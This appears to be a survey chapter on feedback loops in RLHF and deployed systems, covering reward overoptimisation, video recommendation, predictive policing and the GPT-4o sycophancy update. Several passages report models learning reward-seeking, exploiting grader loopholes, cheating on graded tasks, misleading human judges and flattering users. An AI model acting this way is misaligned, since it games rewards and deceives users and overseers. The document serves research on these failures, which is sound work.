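A learner can also start greedily and explore only when needed. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) describes such an algorithm, Greedy-First, which switches to exploration if the greedy algorithm does not seem to be converging. In tests on four real datasets, the plain greedy algorithm got stuck on one, where Greedy-First did best. On another, plain greedy did better over the length of the test, although the exploring algorithms would eventually have overtaken it.

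## Theory and experiments with reward models that are wrong

In the DPO experiments, traits grew because training always favored the latest model's answers, whatever their quality. RLHF adds a reward model, which should steer the policy towards answers that people like. But developers fit the reward model to a limited number of comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong, and training makes overrated answers more common. Later rounds can correct these errors or enlarge them, depending mostly on whether anyone labels the new answers and how good the labels are.

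### How a small error grows

A few lines of algebra give Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. For a single prompt, with r(y) as the score of answer y and π₀ as the original policy, training maximises

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))].

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

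J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

Only the second term depends on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, the original policy reweighted by exp(r/β). Statisticians call this *exponential tilting*.

Suppose the original policy gives a good answer and a bad answer equally often. Their true values are 1 and 0, but the reward model scores them 0.4 and 0.6. With β = 1, one update multiplies the odds of the bad answer by e^0.2 ≈ 1.22, and the average true value falls from 0.50 to 0.45. If the developer repeats the update but always restarts from the original policy, the average true value stays at 0.45. If each update instead starts from the policy the previous update produced, ten updates multiply the odds by e² ≈ 7.4, and the average true value falls to 0.12. The average score rises from 0.50 to 0.58 over those ten updates, so a developer who watched only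 the score would think the policy was steadily improving.

Ten chained updates have the same effect as one update with β = 0.1, because the penalty's reference point moves with each update, as it did in the DPO runs.

As 1/β increases, the average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between score and true value among the policy's current answers. The covariance is positive if answers with above-average scores tend to have above-average true values. In the example, the covariance starts at 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05, which almost exactly matches the drop in average true value after the first update. A reward model can be wrong about many answers and still improve the policy, as long as the covariance is positive. But training changes which answers the policy gives, so a reward model that helps at first may become harmful later.

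*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) also treats RLHF as an exponential tilt. The tilt improves quality when the objective is stable and the learned reward matches it, but it can amplify the error when the learned reward is wrong.

### A rare answer with a high score

The example can be extended with a third answer that the original policy gives once in 1,000 samples. Its true value is 0, but the reward model scores it 2. A batch of 100 samples doesn't include it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905. Training on samples can reinforce only answers that the policy has produced, so ten chained updates still lead to an average true value of about 0.12 as long as the rare answer isn't sampled.

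If the reward model is frozen, finding the rare answer lowers the average true value further. Each update then multiplies the odds of the rare answer relative to the bad one by e^1.4 ≈ 4. After ten updates, the policy gives the rare answer 99.95% of the time, and the average true value has fallen from 0.12 to below 0.0001.

It can help if people label the answers the policy finds, because labeling an extreme answer can reveal an error that also affects common ones. Suppose the reward model awards 0.2 points per hundred words, and the good, bad and rare answers are 200, 300 and 1,000 words long. People judge the 1,000-word answer worthless. If refitting the reward model on that label removes the bonus for length, all three answers get the same score, and the policy stays where it began, with an average true value of about 0.50.

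Even a refit that corrected only the rare answer's score would help, because the answer will probably appear eventually. Ten batches of 100 samples from the original policy have a 63% chance of including it. Exploration therefore hurts with a frozen reward model and helps with fresh, accurate labels. The seller who lost by experimenting was in the same position as a learner with a frozen reward model, since none of its results could lead it to the truth.

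### Optimism and pessimism

In ordinary online RLHF, people label answers that the policy happens to produce. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, call this passive exploration and point out that it may never reach an excellent answer that the policy is very unlikely to produce. An *optimistic* method raises the scores of answers that little is known about. The policy then produces more of them, and people can judge whether they deserve the higher scores.

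This works only if the learner receives the judgements and they are sound. *Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people's choices follow the logistic formula for preferences, with a fixed true reward that lies within known limits. The paper also shows that even sound labels can contain little information. Suppose a weak answer has a true reward of 0 and two strong ones have rewards of 5 and 6. People prefer the strong answers to the weak one 99.3% and 99.8% of the time. Each strong answer must be compared with the weak one about 2,000 times before the difference between these percentages reaches two standard errors. If people compare the strong answers with each other, they prefer the better one 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough.

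An algorithm that always compares new answers with those of the original model learns less and less as the policy improves. Chen, Chen and colleagues periodically replace the comparison model with a newer policy. The number of labels their method needs grows as a power of the reward range, whereas earlier bounds grew exponentially in that range.

Optimistic bonuses can also fail to encourage exploration. A common version fits the reward model to the labels but adds a bonus for making the best achievable value of J large. That value is β log Z, as derived above. Adding the same constant to every score raises this value by that constant without changing the predicted preferences or the policy. Li and colleagues prove that, under a KL penalty, this bonus leads to the same policies as no bonus. With several other penalties, it favours answers that the original model gives often.

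Chen, Chen and colleagues, by contrast, describe methods of this type as provably efficient. The proof by Li and colleagues does not fix the overall level of the scores. If one answer's score were fixed, the bonus could grow only by raising other scores relative to it, which would change the policy. Li and colleagues' own bonus depends directly on how rarely the original model gives an answer. In their experiments, it generally produced better-aligned models than passive exploration.

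A *pessimistic* method lowers scores that the labels do not support. It suits a developer who cannot collect more comparisons. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) train a reward model against the answers that exploit it. A base policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the current reward model picks the one with the highest score. Training then lowers the scores of the picked answers relative to the scores of a reference policy's answers, while still fitting the reward model to the human comparisons. In the example, nobody has labelled the rare answer, so its score can fall without contradicting any label.

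On a standard summarisation dataset, best-of-several summaries chosen with the pessimistic reward model won 39.2% of comparisons with human-written summaries, up from 32.0% for those chosen with the ordinary reward model. Xu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the pessimistic scores without a KL penalty. The policy moved far from the original data and still performed well. This suggests that distance from the original policy is only a rough guide to where a reward model fails.

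Their guarantee covers comparisons with policies whose answers are well represented in the data. If the rare answer were worth 2, a pessimistic reward model might keep the policy from choosing it, while an optimistic method with fresh labels would find it and raise the average true value to nearly 2.

### Four rounds of RLHF

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether collecting new labels and retraining the reward model prevents overoptimisation. Human labels would have been expensive and hard to check, so they simulated them with a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on these labels. The policy was a language model with 410 million parameters.

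In each of four iterations, the current policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose one answer from each pair. The researchers trained a new small reward model on these choices and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning with its scores as the reward. They repeated nearly every setup with eight random seeds and measured success by the gold model's score on unseen instructions.

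The KL penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, so the ideal policy would multiply an answer's odds by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 for a lead of 0.001 in score. The penalty therefore did little to restrain the policy, and how far the policy moved probably depended more on how long it was trained.

After one iteration, the gold score followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling, and it dropped below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original exceeded about 200. Wolf and colleagues then compared three sets of design choices.

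| Choice | Options | Result by the fourth iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling gave the highest gold scores |
| Reward model | Latest only, mean or minimum score of all so far, or averaged weights | Combining small models brought no clear gain; with larger ones, the mean and the minimum came close to pooling |
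| Starting policy | Original, latest, or a point in between | The original was the most robust |

Refreshing the reward model helped a lot when each iteration restarted from the original policy. The gold score then stayed positive even far from that policy, and the gap between the small model's scores and the gold scores narrowed. Most methods improved little after the third iteration, and some overoptimisation remained under every design.

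Pooling probably worked best because it supplied more data. By the fourth iteration, the pooled set held four times as many comparisons as the latest round alone. A sample the size of one round, drawn from all four, did only slightly better than the latest round, so variety without extra data added little. Wolf and colleagues connect the benefit of pooling with an earlier finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that larger training sets reduce overoptimisation. Old comparisons may also have helped because a policy that restarts from the original passes through its earlier kinds of answer again, and the latest comparisons don't cover those. The experiment had no run with 4,000 comparisons on the latest policy's answers, so it can't separate the two explanations.

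When training started from the latest policy, that policy overoptimised again in the second iteration and did not recover. Its mean gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Its answers had become less varied, which left reinforcement learning with little to select from. Starting from a point between the old and new policies worked better on average, but the worst runs still could not recover. Correcting the reward model therefore does not always repair a policy already trained on a faulty one. Restarting avoids this problem but, as with DPO, discards earlier progress.

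### Reward models that fall behind

Two experiments from 2026 used much larger models and tracked the reward model's accuracy during training. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the policy, a 27-billion-parameter model called Qwen3.8-27B, learned to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. A proposal's true reward is the improvement it brings when someone trains a model with it. One test can take 45 hours on a high-end chip, and the researchers estimated that testing every proposal in a modest run would cost over $16 million. They instead based the reward on predictions by another language model, GPT-6 Sol, whose prompt contained the results of 100 real experiments.

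In one version, those 100 results never changed. In the other, the researchers paused training several times, tested some of the proposals the predictor currently rated highest, and added the results to its prompt. They measured how often the predictor correctly ranked two proposals from the current policy, which random guessing would do 50% of the time.

With fixed results, the predictor's accuracy fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128. This is worse than chance, so further training would tend to favour the worse proposal. With refreshed results, accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%. The predictor's parameters were frozen in both versions. The researchers also scored one set of proposals from step 96 both ways. Accuracy was 61% with the refreshed results and 46% with the original ones, so the difference did not arise only because one policy's proposals were easier to rank.

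One case closely resembles the rare answer above. The predictor forecast that a change to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights, would help a family of small models called NanoChat, but the change did harm in a real test. In the version with fixed results, the share of NanoChat proposals containing this change grew from 30% to 79% by step 64. In the version with refreshed results, the first refresh included a real test of the change, and the share fell to 8%.

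Choosing what to test mattered as much as testing. By step 96, with 200 real experiments in each case, testing the top-rated proposals had led to an average improvement of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, compared with 10.8 for testing random proposals from the current policy and 14.8 for starting with 100 extra results. Lin and colleagues explain that testing top-rated proposals catches the overestimates that training is about to reinforce, which random tests can miss.

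However, such tests correct the predictor only when it overrates a proposal. A good proposal that it underrates won't reach the top of the list, so nobody will test it, just as a bank never sees how the applicants it rejects would have repaid. Lin and colleagues also gave the policy a bonus for less common kinds of proposal, which may partly offset this.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied tasks with no objective measure of success. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments for AI safety research. Stronger Claude models served as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. Ye and Benton then measured what percentage of these gains a weaker, cheaper judge could recover.

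With a frozen judge, the expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps. Stopping at the best checkpoint recovered only 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans. Rewriting the judge's instructions after each round recovered at most about 35%. Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's full written assessments of new answers recovered 80–100%, using between a twentieth and a third as many expert judgements as direct training.

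Fresh labels alone were not enough. When the story judge learned only the expert's numerical scores, without the written reasons, overoptimisation returned within 200 steps of every refresh. Each refresh restored the judge's agreement with the expert on the current stories, but the agreement soon disappeared as the stories changed. A judge trained on full assessments stayed accurate for much longer. How often developers must refresh a reward model therefore depends on how well it generalises.

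Ye and Benton derive a version of the covariance rule for their setting. Under this rule, the expert's score should rise if it correlates with the judge's score among the current answers. The rule was useful but not reliable, since in some later rounds the expert's score fell even though the correlation was positive. Choosing examples on which the judge was uncertain or disagreed with the expert did not improve the rewritten instructions. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

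### Rewards that contain no information

The covariance rule predicts that training on a reward unrelated to quality will neither help nor harm, apart from noise. For example, if each answer's reward is a coin flip, its covariance with true value is zero on average. Some experiments on mathematical reasoning contradicted this prediction. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews the dispute over these *spurious rewards*.

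Shao and colleagues reported large gains from coin-flip rewards for Qwen-Math models on a standard set of problems, but not for several other model families. They traced the gains to *clipping*, a safeguard that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.6 can gain 0.12, while one with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already tends to write. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen-Math had probably already seen the test problems, so the training may have brought out memorised answers. Oertell and colleagues found no consistent gains and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithms and the evaluation.

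Chen, Li and colleagues instead argue that clipping gives no useful learning signal, and they prove limits on its effect. Clipping does make the model's answers less varied, but this alone does not guarantee better answers. They also find gains from coin-flip rewards in the Llama and QwQ model families, so Qwen-Math's memorisation of problems cannot explain all such gains.

Later work indicates that the effect depends on the model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later, on identical answers with identical random rewards. The two versions learned different things, which only a difference between the models could explain. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), coin-flip rewards had no detectable effect on a Qwen model's mathematics. Rewards from a judge that never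 saw the correct answers raised the model's accuracy by 4 percentage points more than coin flips did, and worked about as well as an answer key.

A rise in a model's test score after training is weak evidence that the reward measured the right thing. The comparison with random rewards in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* gives better evidence, because it separates the effect of the reward from other effects of training.

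### Habits that spread because graders reward them

Training can also spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. Suppose a share p of the policy's answers shows the trait, and these answers score s points higher on average than the rest. The trait then spreads at a rate equal to the covariance between trait and score, p(1 − p)s, which is zero if the trait never appears. For the same s, a trait found in half of all answers spreads about 25 times as fast, in percentage points, as one found in 1% of them.

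Biologists know this relationship as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the relationship on a simple simulated policy whose reward depended only on an answer's quality. A separate trait that tended to occur in better answers became more common, and one that tended to occur in worse answers became rarer. The equation closely matched these changes.

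The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to a language model in development. Its developers used the spread of rewards before reinforcement learning began to predict how much training would raise each part of the reward. Across 318 training runs, the predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. The developers also found that changes to the reward function predicted how far misbehaviour would decline, so the same process can remove a bad trait if the reward penalises it.

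The trait that most concerns safety researchers is *reward-seeking*, a general strategy for exploiting errors in a reward. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will reward and does that, regardless of what its users or developers want. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common, and tests it on several training setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work on all of them, including reward-seeking.

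Exponential tilting shows why. Suppose reward-seeking starts out 10,000 times rarer than a local habit that earns the same reward on one task. Training on that task alone multiplies the odds of both by, say, e²⁰, so the local habit stays 10,000 times as common. If the developer splits the same amount of training across ten tasks, each with its own local habit, the odds of each habit grow only by a factor of e². Reward-seeking works on every task, so its odds still grow by e²⁰, and it ends up about 6,600 times as common as any local habit. This assumes that reward-seeking learned on one task carries over fully to the others. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, found a similar trade-off in a toy model, where more varied training could make up for a lower starting probability.

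Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader rewarded.

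How far the habit of exploiting flawed rewards spreads seems to depend on whether a task appears to be graded. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models on four games with built-in loopholes, which the models often learned to exploit without being told to. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. It cheated on many other graded tasks, but it refused to help with terrorism or to "go rogue" as reliably as the ordinary model did. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader visible, they could get it to do these things too.

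### Labellers who keep making the same mistake

Fresh labels correct a reward model only if the labels are right. Random mistakes do limited damage. In the two-answer example, careful people would prefer the good answer 73% of the time. If they accidentally pressed the wrong button in a fifth of all comparisons, they would select it 64% of the time. The reward model would underestimate the gap between the answers but still rank them correctly, and more labels would make the ranking more certain.

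Consistent mistakes are different, because more labels make the reward model more certain of the wrong ranking. Suppose that half of a policy's answers are correct and, independently, 5% are flattering. A correct answer is worth 1 point more than an incorrect one. Flattery takes away half a point of true value, but labellers enjoy it and add half a point instead. The reward model learns their preferences perfectly. With β = 1 and each update starting from the last policy, the results are:

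| Updates | Correct answers | Flattering answers | Labellers' average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 73% | 8% | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 95% | 19% | 1.05 | 0.86 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 89% | 1.44 | 0.56 |
| 20 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The labels help at first, because answers differ mainly in whether they are correct. Once nearly all answers are correct, most of the remaining differences in score come from flattery, and the covariance between score and true value turns negative. This leads to overoptimisation even though the reward model fits the labels without error. New labels cannot correct it, because the labellers prefer the later answers. A possible real case is a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic, perhaps partly because of users' ratings.

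The remedies described above give little protection here. Pooling old and new comparisons collects more examples of the same mistake. An optimistic bonus may lead the policy to new forms of flattery, which the labellers will then approve. A pessimistic reward model lowers only scores that the labels don't support, so it won't correct the high scores that these labels give to flattery.

Wolf and colleagues' experiment could not detect this problem, because the gold model both supplied the labels and measured success. If it had consistently overrated flattery, its scores would have improved steadily, like those in the labellers' column of the table. Ye and Benton's experiment has the same limitation, since the expert model was also used for both purposes. Lin and colleagues' labels came from training runs and so don't depend on a judge's impression, though a model with lower error on held-out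 text is not necessarily safe or useful.

The labellers' mistakes may also get worse as the policy changes. Wen and colleagues, whom Ye and Benton cite, reported in 2025 that language models can learn through RLHF to mislead the people who judge them. When this happens, the policy and the labels both get worse, because the policy's new answers are the ones that people are worst at judging.

Anchoring limits the damage. If the developer always restarts from the original policy with β = 1/3, the result is the table's row for three updates, however many times the process is repeated. But choosing 1/3 requires knowing where the true value peaks, which can't be determined from the labellers' scores. The developer would need evidence that isn't affected by the labellers' mistake, such as how well people fare after following the advice.

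## Observations of deployed systems

In a simulation, researchers know the true reward of every action because they chose it, but nobody knows the true rewards for a system used by a video site or a police force. Observing such systems is still worthwhile, because proofs and simulations cannot show how often the conditions for a harmful loop occur in practice, or how much harm the loop does when they occur.

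Those costs are hard to find if the system never explores. Suppose a site has shown one video a million times, with an average viewing time of three minutes, and has never shown a second video. Its records would look the same whether people would have watched the second video for one minute or for ten. If the site had shown the second video to a random 1% of visitors, 10,000 visits would have produced about 100 viewings. If those viewing times had a standard deviation of two minutes, their average would have a standard error of only 0.2 minutes. Without such viewings, the site could forecast the first video perfectly, as at a self-fulfilling stable point, and still not detect the loss.

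### Measuring exploration on a video platform

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports live experiments on one of the largest short-video platforms, which serves billions of users. The platform's usual system selects candidates from billions of videos, scores hundreds of them for each user and shows the highest-scoring ones, with no explicit exploration.

Companies normally test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with another group. Such tests of exploration often show no benefit or a loss. Suppose exploration reduces viewing by 1% among the users who do it, but the good videos it finds later raise viewing by 3% for everyone who can see them. Both groups choose from the same stock of videos, so both gain the 3%, and the test shows a 1% loss even though exploration by all users would bring a net gain of 2%. A small test group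 also has little effect on the stock, because if only 5% of users explore all the videos, each video gets very little extra attention.

Su and colleagues therefore split both users and videos. Each group had 5% of the users, who saw only the group's own 5% of the videos. This kept one group's discoveries out of the other and gave each video as much exploration as it would get if all users explored all videos. The researchers also kept each creator's videos in one group, since success with one video can affect the others.

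In the exploring group, the system reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Once a video received a set number of positive responses, it lost access to these places and had to compete normally. The researchers then counted the videos that succeeded without this help.

| Positive responses after the help ended | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
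| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The usual system had therefore missed potential hits as well as videos for small audiences. The gap in the seven-day counts widened over time because creators in the exploring group started to produce more videos that found an audience. A standard bandit model leaves out this benefit because its set of arms is fixed.

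These figures count successful videos and don't measure viewers' satisfaction. To connect the two, Su and colleagues hid a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in proportion to the loss of successful videos, and the drop grew over time. They infer that adding videos would have the opposite effect. This inference is less certain than the measurements, because hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, which people may miss more than they would value additional new videos. Su and colleagues expect the benefit of adding videos to level off at some point.

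Another experiment tested the learning loop more directly by keeping the training data separate. In an ordinary test, both groups' models train on the same pooled records, so both benefit from any information gained through exploration. The researchers instead trained one model on data from exploring users and another on data from the usual system, then used both models in the same system without exploration. The model trained on exploration data satisfied more users, and its lead kept growing over three months. Because the two models differed only in their data, the result shows that the usual system's own choices had kept useful information out of its training data.

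Exploration does not always make results worse in the short term. Su and colleagues also added a form of posterior sampling to the ranking system and tested it for six weeks with an ordinary split of users. The number of satisfied daily users increased, and people responded positively to 1.25% more topics. Better training data can hardly explain this gain, because both groups shared their data. The researchers suggest that people discovered new interests and liked fresh videos.

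All these gains in satisfaction depend on a model that predicts how users would answer a survey. If that model overrates some kind of video, the experiments will overrate it too.

### Patrols that create records

*Predictive policing* software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. Officers on patrol record offences that nobody had reported, such as drug possession, and later forecasts use these records. The police learn little about such offences in places they don't patrol, just as a bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

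PredPol, one of the best-known American systems, adapted its formula from models of earthquake aftershocks. The forecast crime rate in area r at time t is

μᵣ + Σᵢ θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μᵣ is a background rate and the sum covers the area's past recorded crimes, at times tᵢ. Each new record raises the forecast by θω, and the effect then fades at rate ω. The formula treats a crime that a resident reported in the same way as one that an officer found because the software had sent a patrol there.

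Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied this algorithm to drug records from Oakland, California. In 2010, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them. Estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was fairly even across the city. For 2011, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. The simulated patrols added nothing to the data, so the result is evidence that the algorithm reproduced an existing bias, but not that it created a feedback loop.

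To study the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which targeted patrols increased the recorded crimes in an area by 20%. Forecasts for targeted areas then exceeded those for other areas by a wider margin. But Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% increase rather than measuring it. The comparison with actual drug use also assumes that people commit drug offences where they live, as Lum states in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

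*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of red and black balls. Each colour stands for one of two areas, and each ball for a recorded crime. Every day, the police force draws a ball, puts it back and sends its only officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of that colour.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of patrols sent to each area settles at a random level, and the probability of each level depends only on the initial records. If the urn in the model starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the crime rate is 10% in the first area and 11% in the second, the second area's share of patrols tends to 100%.

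The theorem does not establish how long this takes. In the urn, the second area's records eventually grow in proportion to the first area's records raised to the power 1.1. If both areas start with the same large number of records, the first area's records must grow about ten-billion-fold before the second area has ten times as many. Larger differences in crime rates speed up the process, as does discarding records sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents per day, giving each ball a 1% chance of removal per round. Over 1,000 days, the patrols converged on the first neighbourhood, although it had only 57% of the incidents.

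Reports from residents limit the feedback loop because residents report crimes regardless of where police patrol. If reports and officers' discoveries have equal weight and both reflect the true crime rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first neighbourhood about 60% of patrols in the long run, close to the correct 57%. The risk is therefore greatest for offences that police discover mostly through patrols. But when they simulated PredPol's algorithm, runaway feedback remained possible even with many reports.

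One proposed correction is for the force to keep each discovery in the training data with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, it keeps 10% of the discoveries in A and 90% of those in B. The expected additions from each area are then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 times its crime rate, so they no longer favour the area with more patrols. In simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the true rates. The correction doesn't help if one area gets no patrols, because there are no discoveries to keep. It also can't correct for officers who record the same behaviour more often in one area than in another.

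### What happened in real police forces

Observations of real police forces neither confirm nor rule out a runaway loop. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target areas from either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. The ethnic makeup of those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's target areas as in the analyst's, but the algorithm's areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower under the algorithm in the third.

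The trial is some evidence against the idea that using the algorithm instead of analysts immediately increased bias. It is weaker evidence about slow feedback, because it had the same weakness as an ordinary test of exploration on a video site. The algorithm and the analysts worked in the same divisions, so records that one created could influence the other's later maps. The forecasts also used reported burglaries and car crimes, for which the loop should be weak. Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom helped found PredPol, warn that results could be worse for systems that use arrests or offences where officers have more discretion.

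Independent evidence is scarce, partly because vendors did not release their raw data, according to The Markup (2021). Journalists found millions of PredPol's crime forecasts on an unsecured server, and Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* describes their analysis of 5.9 million forecasts for 38 agencies. The forecasts disproportionately sent officers to neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. But in the 11 departments that shared arrest records, arrest rates in target areas were the same whether or not the software had forecast a crime that day.

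Only one department, in Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied enough patrol records for a test of accuracy. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that 0.6% of the forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault matched a reported crime, as did 0.1% of the burglary forecasts. Officials said they had rarely, if ever, used the software to direct patrols, and officers visited the target area for only 129 of 23,760 forecasts. Accuracy was therefore easier to measure, since patrols could have prevented few of the forecast crimes, but there was almost no feedback loop to observe. Where officers do follow the forecasts, a patrol that finds no crime may mean that the forecast was wrong or that the patrol deterred a crime.

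*Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020 and that Santa Cruz and Oakland later banned predictive policing. PredPol's developer, by then called Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023, and another police technology firm, SoundThinking, hired its engineers.

Feedback loops in predictive policing remain a concern in Britain. *Predictive Policing*, a German blog post about an investigation by WIRED and Liberty Investigates, describes at least 23 forecasting models from the Avon and Somerset police. Auditors found that a burglary model's accuracy stayed below 10% for three years, and they could not locate the models' source code or list of variables. Such missing records would make a feedback loop very hard to detect afterwards. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026)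 lists feedback from offences that patrols discover among the risks for British forces. New evidence for the loop still comes from simulations, such as *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), in which the simulated distribution of police across Baltimore became less even over about a year.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Unlike a police force, a chatbot company can compare a new model with the old one almost immediately. OpenAI made such comparisons before it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

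OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Suppose the main signal deducts 1 point for flattery and users' ratings add 2. If the ratings have a weight of 10% and the main signal has the other 90%, flattery loses 0.7 points overall. Raising the ratings' weight to 25% still leaves flattery with a loss of 0.25 points. A second increase of the same size, to 40%, gives flattery a gain of 0.2 points. Testing either change alone would not reveal the problem.

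OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. The trial relied on users' approval, as the training had, so it could miss the same problems. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Their impressions were the best evidence that didn't depend on users' approval, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

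OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block releases over behavioural problems, even when user trials looked good.

The episode is good evidence that a reward based on user feedback can favour bad behaviour in a real product and that ordinary checks can miss it. It is weaker evidence about repeated feedback, because OpenAI withdrew the model within days. The case therefore shows overoptimisation after one update, not across a series of models that each learned from users of the last. The role of the ratings is also uncertain, since OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and blamed several changes together.

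In its first account, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer, so it doesn't show whether the advice worked out a month later.

This failure was probably easier to notice because the change was sudden. If the same shift had come in many small steps, users might have preferred each version to the one before, and no single release would have stood out. Faster retraining would also leave less time to react. With Cursor's cycle of about five hours, two days of monitoring would span nine or ten updates.

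### Do chatbots narrow what people think?

A chatbot can also change the people who supply its future data. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority and then learn from the people they have influenced. They predict that this will make people's beliefs less varied and eventually entrench false ones, which they call *lock-in*.

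In their mathematical model, an AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making noisy but unbiased observations. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means full trust. People treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it already contains their own. They therefore count the same evidence again each time it passes through the AI. One round trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by

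(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂.

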